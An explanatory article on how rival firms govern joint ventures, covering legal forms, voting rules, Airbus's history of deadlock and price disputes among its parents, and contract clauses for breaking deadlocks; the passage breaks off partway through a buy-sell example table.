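# Deadlock and information sharing in joint ventures between industry rivals

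## What joint ventures between rivals are and how they are run

A joint venture is an undertaking that two or more independent firms own or fund together and jointly control. These firms, called the venture's parents, also run their own businesses outside it. Parents are not always competitors. The accounting firm EY, in *Navigating joint ventures*, found that 40% of the ventures it studied from 2001 to 2019 had parents in different industries, such as a manufacturer and a technology company. When the parents are rivals, each strengthens a firm it competes with elsewhere, and the venture's rules have to allow for that.

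Definitions of a joint venture vary in how much they require. Velez-Calle's *Exploring instances of deviation in joint ventures between partners’ equity share* follows a common scholarly definition, in which firms pool resources inside a shared legal organisation. The accounting definition in Deloitte's *7.2 Definition of a Joint Venture* requires that the venturers consent to every essential decision and that none of them can control the undertaking alone. The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* is much broader and covers almost any joint activity for research, testing, production or the exchange of research information, so a contract alone can qualify. The broad definition fits joint ventures between rivals best, because much of their cooperation takes place through research consortia, which are joint ventures, usually non-profit, that produce research all members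 may use.

Rivals in very different industries have set up cooperative ventures. Competing European aircraft makers founded Airbus in 1970 to build airliners together, while each kept a separate business. Fourteen US chip makers formed Sematech, a research consortium, in 1987 and 1988 to improve their manufacturing, and the Defense Department paid half the budget. Drug companies that compete for the same patients pool clinical data and safety tests through consortia, often with the help of a neutral third party that all members trust to hold each one's confidential data and release only agreed results. Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell to the same customers but cooperate on parts of their safety work.

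### Legal forms: who owns the results and who bears the losses

In an equity joint venture, the parents set up a company and hold its shares. The company is a separate legal entity, so it ordinarily owns its plant, its contracts and its inventions. A parent that brings in a patent can transfer it to the company or keep it and grant a licence, and the World Bank's *Joint Venture Checklist* lists that choice among the points to settle at the outset. The company also owes its own debts, so if it fails, each parent loses only what it invested, unless it has guaranteed the company's borrowing.

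Joint ventures differ in how much of the business they hold. According to EY, 45% mainly coordinate capabilities that the parents keep, such as one parent's factories and another's sales network, and may own little themselves. Another 35% hold everything they need to run the business. The remaining 20% exist to share risk or financing, and one parent typically runs the operation while the others contribute money.

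In a contractual consortium, the parties agree by contract to work together on a project without forming a joint company. Each party is usually paid for its own services instead of taking a share of a common profit. The contract determines who owns the results and sets the limit, if there is one, on each party's liability. Local law can add duties that are not in the contract. The law firm Baker & McKenzie's *International Joint Ventures Handbook* (2015) warns that the law may treat the parties as partners or as agents of one another. Partners generally bear full legal responsibility for the project.

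Joint ventures based on a contract are quicker and cheaper to set up than joint venture companies, and their governance is simpler. They don't protect secrets any better, however. Baker & McKenzie rate the risk to intellectual property as "higher" for both forms, since a parent may end up giving know-how to a competitor.

French law has a hybrid form, the *groupement d'intérêt économique* (GIE), which the Airbus parents chose. According to *Economic Interest Grouping (EIG)*, a guide from the French government's Directorate for Legal and Administrative Information, a GIE has legal personality and its own assets, as a company does, but its members are jointly liable for its debts without limit, so a creditor can pursue any one member for the whole of a debt. The grouping must extend its members' existing business and may not replace it, so rivals that form one remain independent. Each member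 pays tax on its own share of the profit.

A membership non-profit has no shares and no profits to divide. Members pay dues and lend staff, the organisation carries out or commissions research, and the members receive the results. As a condition of Sematech's public funding, the U.S. Congress required the consortium to transfer technology "developed and owned by Sematech" promptly to the participants. A member whose favoured project fails loses its dues and its staff's time, which is usually far less than the cost of a failed factory, but it has no stake to sell if it leaves.

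### Parents, boards, managers and committees

In most ventures, the parents sign the founding agreement, supply the money and appoint a board of directors. The board approves plans and budgets, chooses or oversees the chief executive and monitors large investments. Managers, some of them on loan from a parent, run the daily business within spending limits. The consulting firm Ankura regards two committees as standard, one for finance, audit and risk and one for staff and pay, though each is missing from many ventures. Technical committees, where the parents' engineers or scientists review the work, can win the parents' support for a project before it reaches the board. In Ankura's experience, committees also multiply over time and can hinder a venture.

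Chambers' *Joint Ventures 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, lists simpler arrangements, in which the parents manage the venture together by unanimous decision, or one parent manages it and needs the others' consent only for certain major steps. Velez-Calle collected joint venture contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2000 and 2016, and found that 164 of the 510 contracts between two parents (32%) set up no board.

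When a joint venture has a board, the partners' shares of the seats often differ from their ownership shares. The two matched exactly in only 41% of the 265 contracts that gave enough detail. The gap averaged about seven percentage points but could be much wider. Higa Corporation and Bio Clean, for example, each owned half of a venture but split its board 80 to 20. Boards in the sample had about four members, too few to match some ownership splits exactly. International ventures had larger gaps than domestic ones, which Velez-Calle attributes partly to the extra seats that a local parent receives for its contacts and knowledge.

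Parents rarely leave everything to the board. They draw up a list of reserved matters, decisions that the venture's managers may not take without the consent of all parents or of a set majority. The World Bank suggests a typical list:

- changes to the company's articles, its share capital or the nature of its business
- major purchases and sales
- the annual budget, borrowing limits, and spending above an agreed figure
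- dividends
- the appointment and dismissal of key managers
- significant dealings in intellectual property
- dealings between the venture and its own parents.

The last two items deserve the most care in a venture between rivals, because they are where one parent can most easily gain at another's expense. The law firm Foot Anstey notes in *Joint Ventures* that a reserved matter goes to each parent at its own corporate level, not to the director that parent appointed.

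This separation helps because directors are supposed to act for the venture, but a parent usually employs them and decides their careers. Gore-Randall and Daniel (2026), in *The Board Can Make or Break a Joint Venture*, add a second conflict: a parent that sells services to the venture can earn more from them than from its share of the profits, and will then judge the venture partly as a customer. A survey by their employer, Boston Consulting Group, found that the board was at least partly responsible for the trouble in as many as one in three failed ventures. *Closing the Governance Gap in Joint Ventures*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports a survey of directors and chief executives from more than 250 ventures, in which fewer than 10% thought their governance high-performing and almost half called it weak. Both findings come from people who advise ventures for a living, so the exact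 proportions are less reliable than the general finding that many ventures are poorly governed.

### Voting rules

A simple majority is more than half of the votes. A supermajority is any higher threshold set by the parents or the law, such as two-thirds, 75% or 90%. Unanimity requires everyone's consent. The effect of each rule depends on how the votes are divided. Suppose three parents hold 45%, 35% and 20%. Under a simple majority, any two can outvote the third. Under a 75% threshold, a proposal needs the votes of both the 45% and 35% parents, so either can block it, while the 20% parent cannot block anything alone. Under unanimity, all three have a veto. A 90% threshold, which some ventures use for the annual budget, gives a veto to any parent with more than 10%, which here includes all three.

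In a 50-50 venture, each of the two parents holds half the votes, so even a simple majority needs both. Some agreements give the chair a casting vote to break ties. Without one, a disagreement becomes a deadlock, in which the parents cannot agree on a decision that needs the consent of more than one of them.

The 50-50 split is nonetheless the most common ownership structure among the 600 largest ventures formed since 1990, according to Ankura's *Who's in Charge?* (2020), which also reports that 50-50 ventures last longer on average. Ankura checked 30 agreements for such ventures against a list of 38 decisions, and almost all required both owners to approve a broad range of them. All 30 required both owners to approve changes to the agreement itself. In practice, this also lets either owner veto new members, even in the 13% of agreements that don't mention admitting them.

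Ankura found that parents with half the shares were more likely to have a say over budgets, policies and new partners than parents with 40% to 49%. Among smaller holdings, size matters less. *Small Stake, Big Voice*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, covers an analysis of 55 agreements with a minority parent. The analysts tested 35 decisions separately and found no correlation between the size of a parent's stake and its likelihood of having a veto. Their explanation is that a parent's investment determines its share while its bargaining strength determines its vetoes, so a firm with 20% of the shares and a technology that nobody else can supply may hold more power than its stake suggests.

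### Why rivals join forces

The most obvious reason for rivals to form a joint venture is to share costs. Some projects are too large for one company to finance, and a firm that could pay for a speculative project alone may prefer to own half of it and bear half the loss if it fails. Rivals can also pool factories or purchasing to reach a lower unit cost than either could alone. EY notes that competitors in declining industries sometimes form ventures to close surplus capacity in an orderly way.

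Common standards and common threats give rivals in particular a reason to form joint ventures. Chip makers had to move to 300-millimetre silicon wafers together because their equipment suppliers could not afford to develop separate new generations of tools for the old and new sizes. Gordon Moore of Intel gave that example at the symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience*. At the same meeting, the lawyer Clark McFadden traced Sematech to the rise of the Japanese chip industry and to a recognition that no American company could develop the manufacturing technology it needed alone.

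Ventures formed for these reasons do not always last. EY followed about 160 ventures announced between 2006 and 2015, each with at least one very large American parent, and only about half lasted more than seven years. This is a rough measure of failure, since some ventures end because they have done their job and many in EY's sample never got beyond a preliminary memorandum.

Rivals who want to cooperate on research usually look for precompetitive work, whose results they agree to share because they expect to compete on what they build from them. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang give an example of how this can save money. Two companies must each complete the same three preliminary projects, at costs P1, P2 and P3, before developing their own products. Company A then spends PA on its product and earns X. Working alone, A spends P1 + P2 + P3 + PA in total. If the two companies share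 the preliminary work, A spends (P1 + P2 + P3)/2 + PA.

If the preliminary projects cost $60 million in total and company A spends another $50 million on a product that earns $100 million, A would lose $10 million alone but gain $20 million by splitting the preliminary cost equally with company B. B is in a similar position, so sharing can bring two products to market instead of none. This assumes that both firms need the same preliminary work and that A's product still earns $100 million after B launches its own. If the two products take customers from each other, the gain shrinks and may disappear. Whether work is precompetitive therefore depends on the members' plans as much as on the science, and firms with different plans will draw the line in different places.

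### Three problems for rival parents

Joint decisions are difficult because every voting rule has a drawback. A simple majority is quick, but it exposes the smaller parents to decisions that favour a competitor. Unanimity protects every parent, but it lets any one of them stop the venture, perhaps for reasons to do with its own competing business. Velez-Calle notes that a parent may even block decisions on purpose to end a venture without breaking the contract. Only about 30% of the contracts in Velez-Calle's sample contained a deadlock clause.

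Sharing knowledge is difficult because a parent can use what it learns from the venture in its own business. Economists use the term "spillover" for the part of a firm's new knowledge that its rivals get without paying for it. A venture creates new ways for this to happen, because engineers work side by side and directors see confidential papers that they may pass to the parent that appointed them. A parent that fears this can protect itself by sending its second-best people and its older methods, but if every parent does so, the venture has little worth sharing.

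Choosing how much risk to take is difficult because the parents do not stand to lose or gain equally. A failed project that one parent can easily write off may threaten another's survival, and a parent with a rival product may welcome a delay to the venture's project. Ankura names the failure to reconcile owners' "competing strategies and investment appetites" as part of the main fear about 50-50 ventures. How much a parent can lose also depends on the venture's legal form. In a GIE, a cautious member can end up paying for a bold one's mistake, while a company's shareholder can usually lose only what it put in. Some risks also fall on people who have no vote, such as airline passengers or patients in a drug trial, and a rule that balances the parents' interests does not by itself protect them.

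## How rival owners reach deadlock: the case of Airbus

One of the two common sources of deadlock between parents is the veto. When a decision needs every parent's consent, it goes ahead only if each parent expects to gain from it. Suppose a project would bring three parents gains of 40, 40 and 25 and cost the fourth parent 5. Together they would gain 100, but the fourth will refuse. The others could pay it a little more than 5 to agree, but they have to rely on its estimate of the loss, which a rival has reason to exaggerate. The project is then delayed while the parents argue about compensation.

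The other source of deadlock is the divided loyalty of directors, who may judge a proposal by its effect on the whole business of the parent that appointed them, including the parts that compete with the other parents. Majority voting removes the veto but not the divided loyalty, and a parent that loses a vote can still delay the work if the venture depends on its factories.

Airbus Industrie, the European aircraft venture formed in December 1970, had both problems, and both were severe. It still lasted until the start of 2001 and won about half of the world market for large airliners.

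### Owners who were also suppliers

Airbus began with two equal owners, the state-owned French manufacturer Aerospatiale and the German company Deutsche Airbus. Deutsche Airbus later became part of Dasa, the aerospace arm of Daimler-Benz. CASA of Spain joined in the early 1970s with 4.2%. British Aerospace (BAe) joined in January 1979 with 20%, which left Aerospatiale and Dasa with 37.9% each. These shares did not change again until the venture ended.

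The parents chose the French GIE form, which carries unlimited joint liability. Ian Massey, Airbus's financial controller, told Flight International's Kingsley-Jones that Airbus might never have happened without this form. He said one of its attractions was that it had "no dominant partner". In the late 1990s, the grouping itself employed about 2,200 people, mostly in management, sales and customer support, while the parents' own Airbus businesses employed close to 30,000, according to the aviation news service FlightGlobal.

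Georges Ville was Airbus's finance director from 1974 to the mid-1980s. He describes how its parent companies governed it in *Les programmes Airbus*, a history from IRSEM, the French defence ministry's research institute. An assembly with one representative for each parent appointed the managing director and approved the accounts. A supervisory board checked the managing director's work on the parents' behalf. The managing director ran the business within the limits the board set, with wide freedom over sales but much less over production, which the parents still controlled.

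By the late 1990s, the supervisory board had seven members: a chairman who had run Daimler-Benz, the presidents of the four parents, and Airbus's own chief executive and financial controller. It decided on work shares and on the launch of new aircraft. Mike Turner, who was responsible for BAe's part in Airbus for seven years, told Chris Jasper of Flight International that the board members were loyal to Airbus, but each also had a commitment to their own company, and "that was a responsibility above Airbus".

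The statutes required unanimity for every strategic decision, so CASA, with a 4.2% stake, had the same formal veto as Aerospatiale. After a review in 1992, the parents let an executive committee settle most operational questions by majority. The committee consisted of the heads of the four parents' aircraft divisions and three Airbus managers. Launches of new aircraft and changes to the venture itself still required unanimity.

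Each parent company also supplied Airbus. It built its part of every aircraft under a fixed-price contract in dollars, then received its ownership share of whatever Airbus earned after paying for all the parts.

### Why the parents argued over prices

A change in the price of parts moved a parent's two incomes in opposite directions. Let w be a parent's share of the work on an aircraft and s its ownership share. Suppose that Airbus agrees to pay D more for that work, spread over all suppliers in proportion to what they do, while the price to airlines and the parents' own costs stay the same. The parent receives wD more as a supplier. Airbus's profit falls by D, so the parent receives sD less as an owner. Its net gain is:

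wD − sD = (w − s)D

A parent whose share of the work exceeds its ownership share gains from higher prices, while a parent whose share of the work is smaller than its ownership share loses. FlightGlobal puts the work shares on the A320, the short-haul aircraft that Airbus launched in 1984, at about 34% for Aerospatiale, 34.6% for Dasa, 24% for BAe and 5.4% for CASA. The table applies the formula to these figures and treats the remaining 2% as the work of outside suppliers.

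| | Ownership share (s) | A320 work share (w) | Gain if all prices rise and the total bill grows by 100 | Gain if only its own bill grows by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospatiale | 37.9% | 34% | −3.9 | +62.1 |
| Dasa | 37.9% | 34.6% | −3.3 | +62.1 |
| BAe | 20% | 24% | +4.0 | +80.0 |
| CASA | 4.2% | 5.4% | +1.2 | +95.8 |
| Outside suppliers | none | 2% | +2.0 | |

A general rise in prices therefore moved money from the two largest owners to the other owners. This mattered whenever the parents agreed on terms that applied to all of them, such as an inflation formula, but the sums were small, at most 4 in every 100. The last column shows that each parent had a much stronger incentive to raise only its own price. A parent that did so by 100 kept the full 100 as a supplier and lost only its ownership share of that amount as an owner. All four parents therefore had reason to push up their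 own prices and hold down the others', and the smallest owner had the most to gain. Their only shared restraint was the airline market, since an aircraft with expensive parts is harder to sell at a profit.

Turner, who saw this conflict from the inside, told Jasper in the interview that the parents needed many years after the launch of the A320 to agree on what each should receive for its work. A parent's tactics in each project depended on whether it was "above partnership share or below partnership share". By then the sums were so large that half a percent made a huge difference. Airbus's annual sales reached roughly $10 billion in the late 1990s, and half a percent of that is $50 million a year.

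The parents could have avoided some of this haggling by charging their actual costs. Their negotiators tried that first, but the talks stalled because no parent would open its books to the others. Starting in 1974, experts from all the parents negotiated fixed prices instead. Ville writes in the IRSEM history that they used every means, including lies, to strengthen their positions, and that the group came to be known in French as the "committee of liars". They often agreed only after production had started. Airbus used provisional prices in the meantime, so a parent that liked its provisional price had little reason to hurry.

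Ville still defends fixed prices, because a parent that cut its costs kept the saving. In Ville's view, earlier European projects with open accounts, such as Concorde, gave people little incentive to be efficient. However, under fixed prices nobody could see the full profit or loss on an aircraft. In 1988, the parents created a finance post to add up everyone's costs, but then refused to supply the figures. Faced with the threat of a price war with Boeing, Massey, the second person to hold the post, eventually told the parents to cut their costs by 25%, whatever those costs were.

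The division into two incomes also confused outsiders. Harrison (1999), in *Corporate Profile* in The Independent, wrote that Airbus bore the losses and the currency risk while the parents booked the profit. The claim about losses and profit is right only for the parents' accounts as suppliers. They could report a profit on their parts in 1998, when Airbus lost £120 million, but as owners they had to share that loss. The claim about currency does not fit the contracts. A parent that paid its workers in francs or pounds and received a fixed price in dollars carried the exchange-rate risk itself, and Ville says the rules were meant to work this way.

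The most serious quarrel over money began in May 1974, when Air France paid 62 million francs for the first aircraft that Airbus delivered. The parents had not yet agreed how to divide such receipts. Ville, who had started as finance director that month, sent the whole sum to Aerospatiale, which had spent far more on equipment than Deutsche Airbus, the German parent. Deutsche Airbus called the payment partisan and stopped financing Airbus. Aerospatiale then stopped as well, and Ville announced that Airbus would pass on no more receipts until the parents had settled the rules. Transfers between Airbus and its parents stopped for more than two years.

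Agreement on principles in September 1976 ended the freeze, and the presidents of Airbus and its three parents at the time approved the full rules in March 1978, retroactive to 1970. Ville believes the crisis helped, because nothing less would have made people with the power to commit their companies negotiate for so long. The sequence of events supports this conclusion, though it is convenient for Ville, who had imposed part of the freeze. The delay hurt each side, and neither could get at the money alone. The parents never formally signed the detailed contracts, but they ran Airbus under them for as long as it remained a GIE.

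### Delay and decisions by one parent

The veto at Airbus caused many delays but few outright refusals. Airbus and its parents could not agree on a technical director in 1974, so Roger Béteille, the general manager, did both jobs until one of the two candidates withdrew because of ill health in 1976. A request for more office space took from 1979 to 1981 to settle. Ville saw this delay as a way for the parents to remind Airbus who was in charge, and noted that they chose administrative matters for this because delays there did not harm the aircraft programme.

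In early 1985, the managing director's term ended with no successor in place. The parents had found none of the French candidates acceptable, and they also rejected a slate that Airbus's own managers proposed. They appointed Béteille for three months to gain time, then agreed to give each large parent a post, with a French managing director, a German general manager and a British finance director. The German general manager, who had expected more authority than the new managing director would give up, left within a year.

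A veto can only stop a joint venture from doing something new. It cannot make a parent continue work in its own factories. In early 1977, Airbus's German parent decided to cut production from two aircraft a month to one. According to the IRSEM history, this was against the statutes, but the other parents could not build complete aircraft without German parts, and the supervisory board accepted the cut in February. Orders recovered that same year, but Airbus took two years to return to its earlier rate and lost the production of 12 aircraft when airlines wanted them.

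Félix Kracht, the head of production and himself a German, called the production cut the only mistake in the running of the programme up to 1979. But the German parent had reason to be cautious. Airbus had taken one order in eighteen months, and at the end of 1976 it had 28 aircraft in production and buyers for only 12 of them. Each parent had money tied up in its own unfinished parts. A board that could act by majority might have compared the costs of waiting and of cutting production, but at Airbus the parent most worried about its own costs decided for everyone.

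The parents' other businesses also caused delay. Airbus wanted to launch the A319, a shorter version of the A320, and Ville reports that airlines strongly wanted it. But Aerospatiale and Deutsche Airbus hoped to fill that gap in the market with an aircraft of about 100 seats that they planned to develop with China, outside Airbus. The A319 was not launched until June 1993, after those plans had faded and Airbus's managing director, Jean Pierson, had pushed for the launch.

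People who worked at Airbus disagree about how much harm the unanimity rule did. Ville accepts that it could lead to an impasse but says it never blocked a strategic decision. Massey told Kingsley-Jones that it made major business decisions slower and less sound. Ville helped write the statutes and admits to being attached to them, while Massey was arguing for their replacement. Their accounts can both be true if the rule did harm by delaying decisions rather than blocking them. Ville's own history includes enough late decisions to support Massey on speed, and the success of the aircraft suggests that the parents usually reached a workable answer eventually.

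### What held the venture together

The parent companies tolerated so much conflict partly because their governments helped fund them. Japan's trade ministry (METI, 2012) describes launch aid, the main form of support, as low-interest loans that the borrower did not have to repay if sales fell short of a set number. For the A320, France lent the French parent up to 75% of its development costs, to be repaid over the first 600 aircraft, with a royalty on each later sale. Germany financed the German parent's whole share, and Britain lent £250 million.

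These terms gave each parent less reason to use its veto. A parent that must pay for a failed aircraft itself has good reason to refuse the launch, and under a GIE it may have to pay for the other parents' failures too. If its government bears much of the loss, a refusal protects far less of its own money. The aid also made the division of work harder to change. From 1974, each government paid for all the work done in its own country, a change that Ville opposed at the time. Moving work across a border therefore also moved its cost from one national budget to another.

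By Ville's estimate, the German government had lent its manufacturer 7.5 billion marks by the end of 1998 and received 3.5 billion back, and had given it another 6 billion in other forms. In May 2011, the appeals body of the World Trade Organization upheld a finding that subsidies to Airbus had seriously harmed American interests. According to a summary quoted by the legal news site beSpacific, the ruling covers launch aid for Airbus models from the first A300 to the A380. It concerned the damage to competitors and did not address whether the parents would have separated without the aid.

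Another reason was that the alternatives were worse. In the mid-1970s, the French government backed a plan to build a 150-seat aircraft with the American company McDonnell Douglas. According to a former ministerial adviser whom Ville quotes, the government was ready to break up Airbus to get it. The talks ended in March 1977. McDonnell Douglas had offered to pay only 15% of the development costs, while keeping the most valuable work and all the sales for itself. A year later, Boeing invited BAe to build the wing of its 757. The British government liked the idea, but BAe chose Airbus because it would be a part-owner there and only a subcontractor at Boeing.

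Leaving was also risky. Ville recalls in the IRSEM history that nobody knew how to get out of the agreement between the governments or how to close the GIE, and each parent feared that the first to try would have to pay for the consequences. Customers also wanted to keep the structure because all the parents guaranteed Airbus's commitments, and they refused to let Airbus move their contracts to a company that could offer a weaker guarantee. Finally, the parents generally reported profits from their Airbus work, so most of their quarrels were about how to divide the gains.

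### The failed conversions

The obvious way to end the price conflict was to turn Airbus into an ordinary company. The parents would exchange their Airbus factories for shares, and payments for wings or cockpits would become transfers inside one firm. In the formula above, w would drop out, and each parent would profit from Airbus only in proportion to its shares. But the parents first had to agree on the value of everything each of them contributed. A mistake in valuing a factory would permanently affect its owner's share of the company, whereas one in pricing A320 parts could be corrected on the next programme.

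The idea of turning Airbus into an integrated company took more than a decade to carry out. Four government-appointed advisers recommended it in 1988, as did a committee of the parent companies in 1992. In January 1997, the parents signed a memorandum committing them to convert by the start of 1999, but Ville considers the text so ambiguous that each parent could read it as it liked.

Talks then stalled over how to value the partners' assets and divide control. The French side at first insisted on 50% of the new company, according to Harrison, and BAe demanded compensation, arguing that its factories were more efficient and profitable. By July 1999, the parents had still not exchanged valuations. Turner told Jasper that the four could not agree on whether each had enough vetoes, let alone on the value of the assets.

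Noël Forgeard, who became Airbus's chief executive in 1998, wanted the new company to take major decisions by a two-thirds majority and simple ones by a plain majority, Moxon reported that November. If votes had followed the existing shares, Aerospatiale and Dasa together would have held 75.8%, enough to pass any decision. Either could have blocked a major decision, because the other three parents would have held only 62.1%. BAe and CASA, with 24.2% between them, could not have blocked any. The proposal would have prevented a single small parent from stopping a programme, which helps explain why BAe worried about its vetoes.

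The attempt collapsed at the end of 1998 because BAe and Dasa were planning to merge, and the French feared being outnumbered by a single partner holding 57.9% of the venture. Aerospatiale's president, in Turner's words, was "not prepared to play any more", and the French left the negotiations. BAe then merged with the British electronics business Marconi instead, which angered the Germans. A former Airbus executive told Harrison that the parents no longer trusted one another.

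Turner put the French attitude down to pride. Ville, who had moved from Airbus to Aerospatiale, believed that BAe and Dasa had pushed for reform partly to weaken the French parent, which was still state-owned. Neither is a neutral witness, but both accounts show parents judging a change in Airbus by its likely effect on their position in the wider European aerospace industry.

### How the A380 forced a decision

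The A380, a very large airliner that Airbus planned under the name A3XX, put pressure on the parents to settle. It would cost $10 billion to $12 billion to develop, about a year of Airbus's sales. Under the GIE, each parent raised its own part of the money, so a programme of this size depended on all of their finances and priorities. Turner saw a further problem in sharing the income. Unless they put the factories into one company, the parents would have had to agree on how much a wing was worth compared with a cockpit on a far more expensive aircraft, which had taken them years for the A320.

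Forgeard said in late 1998 that the launch should go ahead once three airlines had committed to about 60 aircraft, whether or not the new company existed by then. But the parents intended to ask their governments for about £2 billion, and according to Harrison, ministers told them there would be no launch aid without the company. Aviation Strategy's *What does EADS mean for Airbus and the A3XX?* (1999) adds that suppliers and airlines, which Airbus wanted to share the risk, preferred a company with open accounts to a consortium whose main members could hide bad numbers. This meant that, for the first time, a parent that held out over the conversion was also putting a new aircraft at risk.

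The number of owners also fell from four to two, which reduced the relationships between them from six to one. In 1999, Aerospatiale, which had by then merged with the private French company Matra and left state ownership, agreed to merge with Dasa. CASA joined them to form EADS, the European Aeronautic Defence and Space Company. A BAe executive told Aviation Strategy that the talks had once been about selling part of BAe to three companies in return for a small part of each of theirs. Now BAe was exchanging one set of assets for one shareholding.

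The two remaining owners, EADS and BAe under its new name of BAE Systems, agreed terms in June 2000. EADS took 80% of the new company and BAE 20%. Airbus's management gained power over all operational and business decisions, and the parents gave up guaranteed work shares, except in some strategic areas. FlightGlobal reported that BAE obtained opt-out clauses and a compensation package. BAE needed these because a 20% owner facing a single 80% owner has no other shareholders to ally with. Airbus launched the A380 at the end of the year, about twelve months later than Forgeard had planned.

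The agreement resolved the conflict over prices, but some arrangements from the old bargains remained. Airbus kept final assembly lines in both Toulouse and Hamburg. Wings for its larger aircraft still went from Britain to Bremen for fitting out, while those for the A320 family left Britain complete. Turner thought that only one of these methods could be the best. The new company expected to save €350 million a year by 2004, a rough indication of what the owners believed the old structure cost them.

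### What happens in other joint ventures

Airbus lasted much longer than most joint ventures, even though its parents were rivals in other markets throughout. In the early 1990s, Aerospatiale and its Italian partner Alenia tried to buy the regional aircraft maker de Havilland Canada, but complaints from BAe and one other company led the European Commission to block the deal. Dasa bought another regional manufacturer, Fokker, in 1993.

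In *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (1996), Park and Russo tested whether rivalry of this kind shortens a venture's life. They applied event history analysis to a database of joint ventures in the electronics industry. This method follows each venture over time, including those still running, and estimates how its characteristics affect the chance that it will end at a given age. Park and Russo analyzed failures separately from ventures that ended because one parent bought them, since a purchase may be a sign of success.

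Competition between the parents outside the venture significantly reduced the venture's chance of survival. The risk of failure rose until a venture's middle years and then declined. Both results come from a single industry, where products change much faster than airliners do. Firms also choose whom to work with, and rivals may form ventures under less favourable conditions than other firms, for example when neither can afford to work alone. Those conditions, rather than the rivalry, could explain some of the extra failures. The Airbus record suggests that rivalry does cause trouble of its own, because the delay of the A319 and the collapse of the 1998 talks can be traced directly to the parents' outside plans.

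It is less clear whether equal control makes matters worse. Ankura found that 50-50 ventures last longer on average, but a long-lived venture can still perform badly. Mantecon, Song and Luo (2016), in *The Control and Performance of Joint Ventures*, examined the boards, contracts and accounts of 109 ventures, of which 66% had equally split boards. Ventures performed better when one parent controlled the board, but only if their contracts also included supermajority voting and option clauses, which typically let a parent buy or sell shares in the venture on agreed terms. This is probably because a minority parent cooperates more fully when the contract protects it against abuse by the majority.

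Parents with equal votes already have a veto, so the same clauses give them less extra protection. Mantecon and colleagues suspect that equal parents ask for them mainly when they doubt the venture and want an easier way to end it. If so, the clauses would be a sign of trouble in 50-50 ventures, even though they are a source of confidence in others.

Mantecon and colleagues also found that assets in joint ventures earned higher returns than assets in subsidiaries fully controlled by one firm. The returns were similar where the venture's contract contained option clauses. Their sample consists of large ventures, and earlier studies of control and performance contradicted one another, so the advantage of a controlling parent remains uncertain. Still, the terms of 2000 followed the pattern that worked best in this sample, because BAE accepted a small minority stake in Airbus and the contract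 gave it a way out.

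## Contract clauses that break a deadlock or end the venture

The Airbus parents had no agreed way to break a deadlock, so each deadlock lasted until somebody gave in or circumstances changed. Lawyers usually advise parents to write a series of remedies into the founding agreement, beginning with more talks and ending with closing the venture.

The agreement first has to state when a disagreement counts as a deadlock. According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, common triggers are failing to settle an issue after two meetings and failing to agree a budget within a set time. Scherer (2018), in *Deadlock Provisions in Equity Joint Venture Agreements*, adds a parent staying away from meetings so that the others cannot hold a valid vote. Parents may also disagree about whether they are deadlocked, so Gardot (2019), in *To Shoot or not to Shoot*, recommends setting a date after which any unsettled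 matter counts as a deadlock.

### Remedies that keep the parents together

The usual first step is escalation, in which the board passes the dispute to the parents' chief executives. Scherer's sample clause gives them 28 days. If they cannot agree, the chief executives of the parents' shareholders get another 28, after which either parent may start the next remedy. Managers dislike reporting that they could not solve a problem, so the prospect of escalation often makes them settle. Escalation helps much less when the dispute comes from the parents' competing businesses, because the chief executives are responsible for those businesses. Ankura reviewed 30 agreements for 50-50 ventures and found escalation in 80% of them. Another 17% provided for mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parents negotiate but cannot impose a result.

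The venture has to keep paying its staff and suppliers while the parents argue. In 30% of the agreements, last year's budget, sometimes increased for inflation, carries over until the parents agree on a new one. This prevents a crisis but favours whichever parent wants no change. A parent that opposes expansion can block it by refusing every new budget.

A casting vote settles a tie on the board. In one Middle Eastern chemicals venture, the parents take turns appointing the chair each year, and the chair has the deciding vote on medium-sized financial matters, such as capital projects of $1 million to $3 million and changes of 5% to 10% to the operating budget. Scherer warns that a parent may delay or rush a decision so that it falls in a year when its own appointee is chair. Restricting the casting vote to medium-sized matters reduces what a parent can gain this way, but it means the vote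 cannot settle the largest disputes.

Parents can also divide the deciding votes by subject. Shell and the Brazilian company Cosan each own half of the two main companies in their Raízen venture. Shell has 51% of the votes in the company that sells fuel, and Cosan has 51% in the one that makes biofuels. Rivals with the same skills have no such obvious way to divide the subjects.

An independent director can also break a tie. About 20% of joint venture boards have one, including directors Ankura counts as "quasi-independent". The parents of a large aerospace and defence venture could not agree on which business opportunities belonged to it, so they gave one independent director the sole power to decide that question and no other vote. Gardot describes a related arrangement in which a trusted outsider holds a small stake in the venture and usually sits on its board. It is hard to find someone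 who knows the industry and whom all the parents consider neutral. The law may also limit an outsider's power. Scherer notes that German law does not let a company's owners give an outsider the final say on essential matters such as liquidation.

Parents can instead send a single dispute to an expert or an arbitrator. An expert follows the procedure set in the contract, while an arbitrator follows formal rules and makes an award that courts in most countries will enforce. Foot Anstey considers expert determination usually cheaper. Arbitration was more common in Ankura's sample, where 57% of the agreements provided for it.

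Both work best when the question has a correct answer, such as whether a machine meets its specification. Parents are often unwilling to let an outsider make business judgements for them, such as whether to launch a new product. "Baseball" arbitration suits disputes about a number. Each parent submits a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged, so an extreme figure is likely to lose. Only one of the 30 agreements used it. If the parents disagree about a single project, a sole-risk clause can let the willing parent carry it out alone.

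### Options and buy-sell clauses

If none of this works, one parent may have to leave. A put option gives a parent the right to sell its shares to the other, and a call option gives it the right to buy the other's shares. The contract typically lets the holder use the option only on certain dates or after certain events, such as a breach by the other parent. Foot Anstey says that a deadlock is unlikely to be one of those events.

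The main difficulty with a buyout is setting the price. A figure fixed at the start soon goes out of date, and a valuation by an outside expert takes time and money. If a deadlock triggers a call option at a low price, the option holder has a reason to cause a deadlock. A "share the wealth" term reduces this incentive by requiring a buyer that soon resells at a profit to give part of the gain to the parent that left.

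A buy-sell clause needs no outside valuation. One parent names a price, and the other must either buy the first parent's shares or sell its own at that price. The American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the risk of ending up on either side of the sale "keeps the first mover honest". Lawyers often call this clause Russian roulette. Economists call it a Texas shootout, a name lawyers generally use for a version in which the second parent can respond with a higher bid.

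Suppose A and B each own half of a venture, and a half share is worth 50 to A and 40 to B. A will sell above 50 and buy below it, while B will sell above 40 and buy below it. The table shows what each parent gains compared with the value it places on its own half.

| Situation | Price named | Result | A's gain | B's gain |
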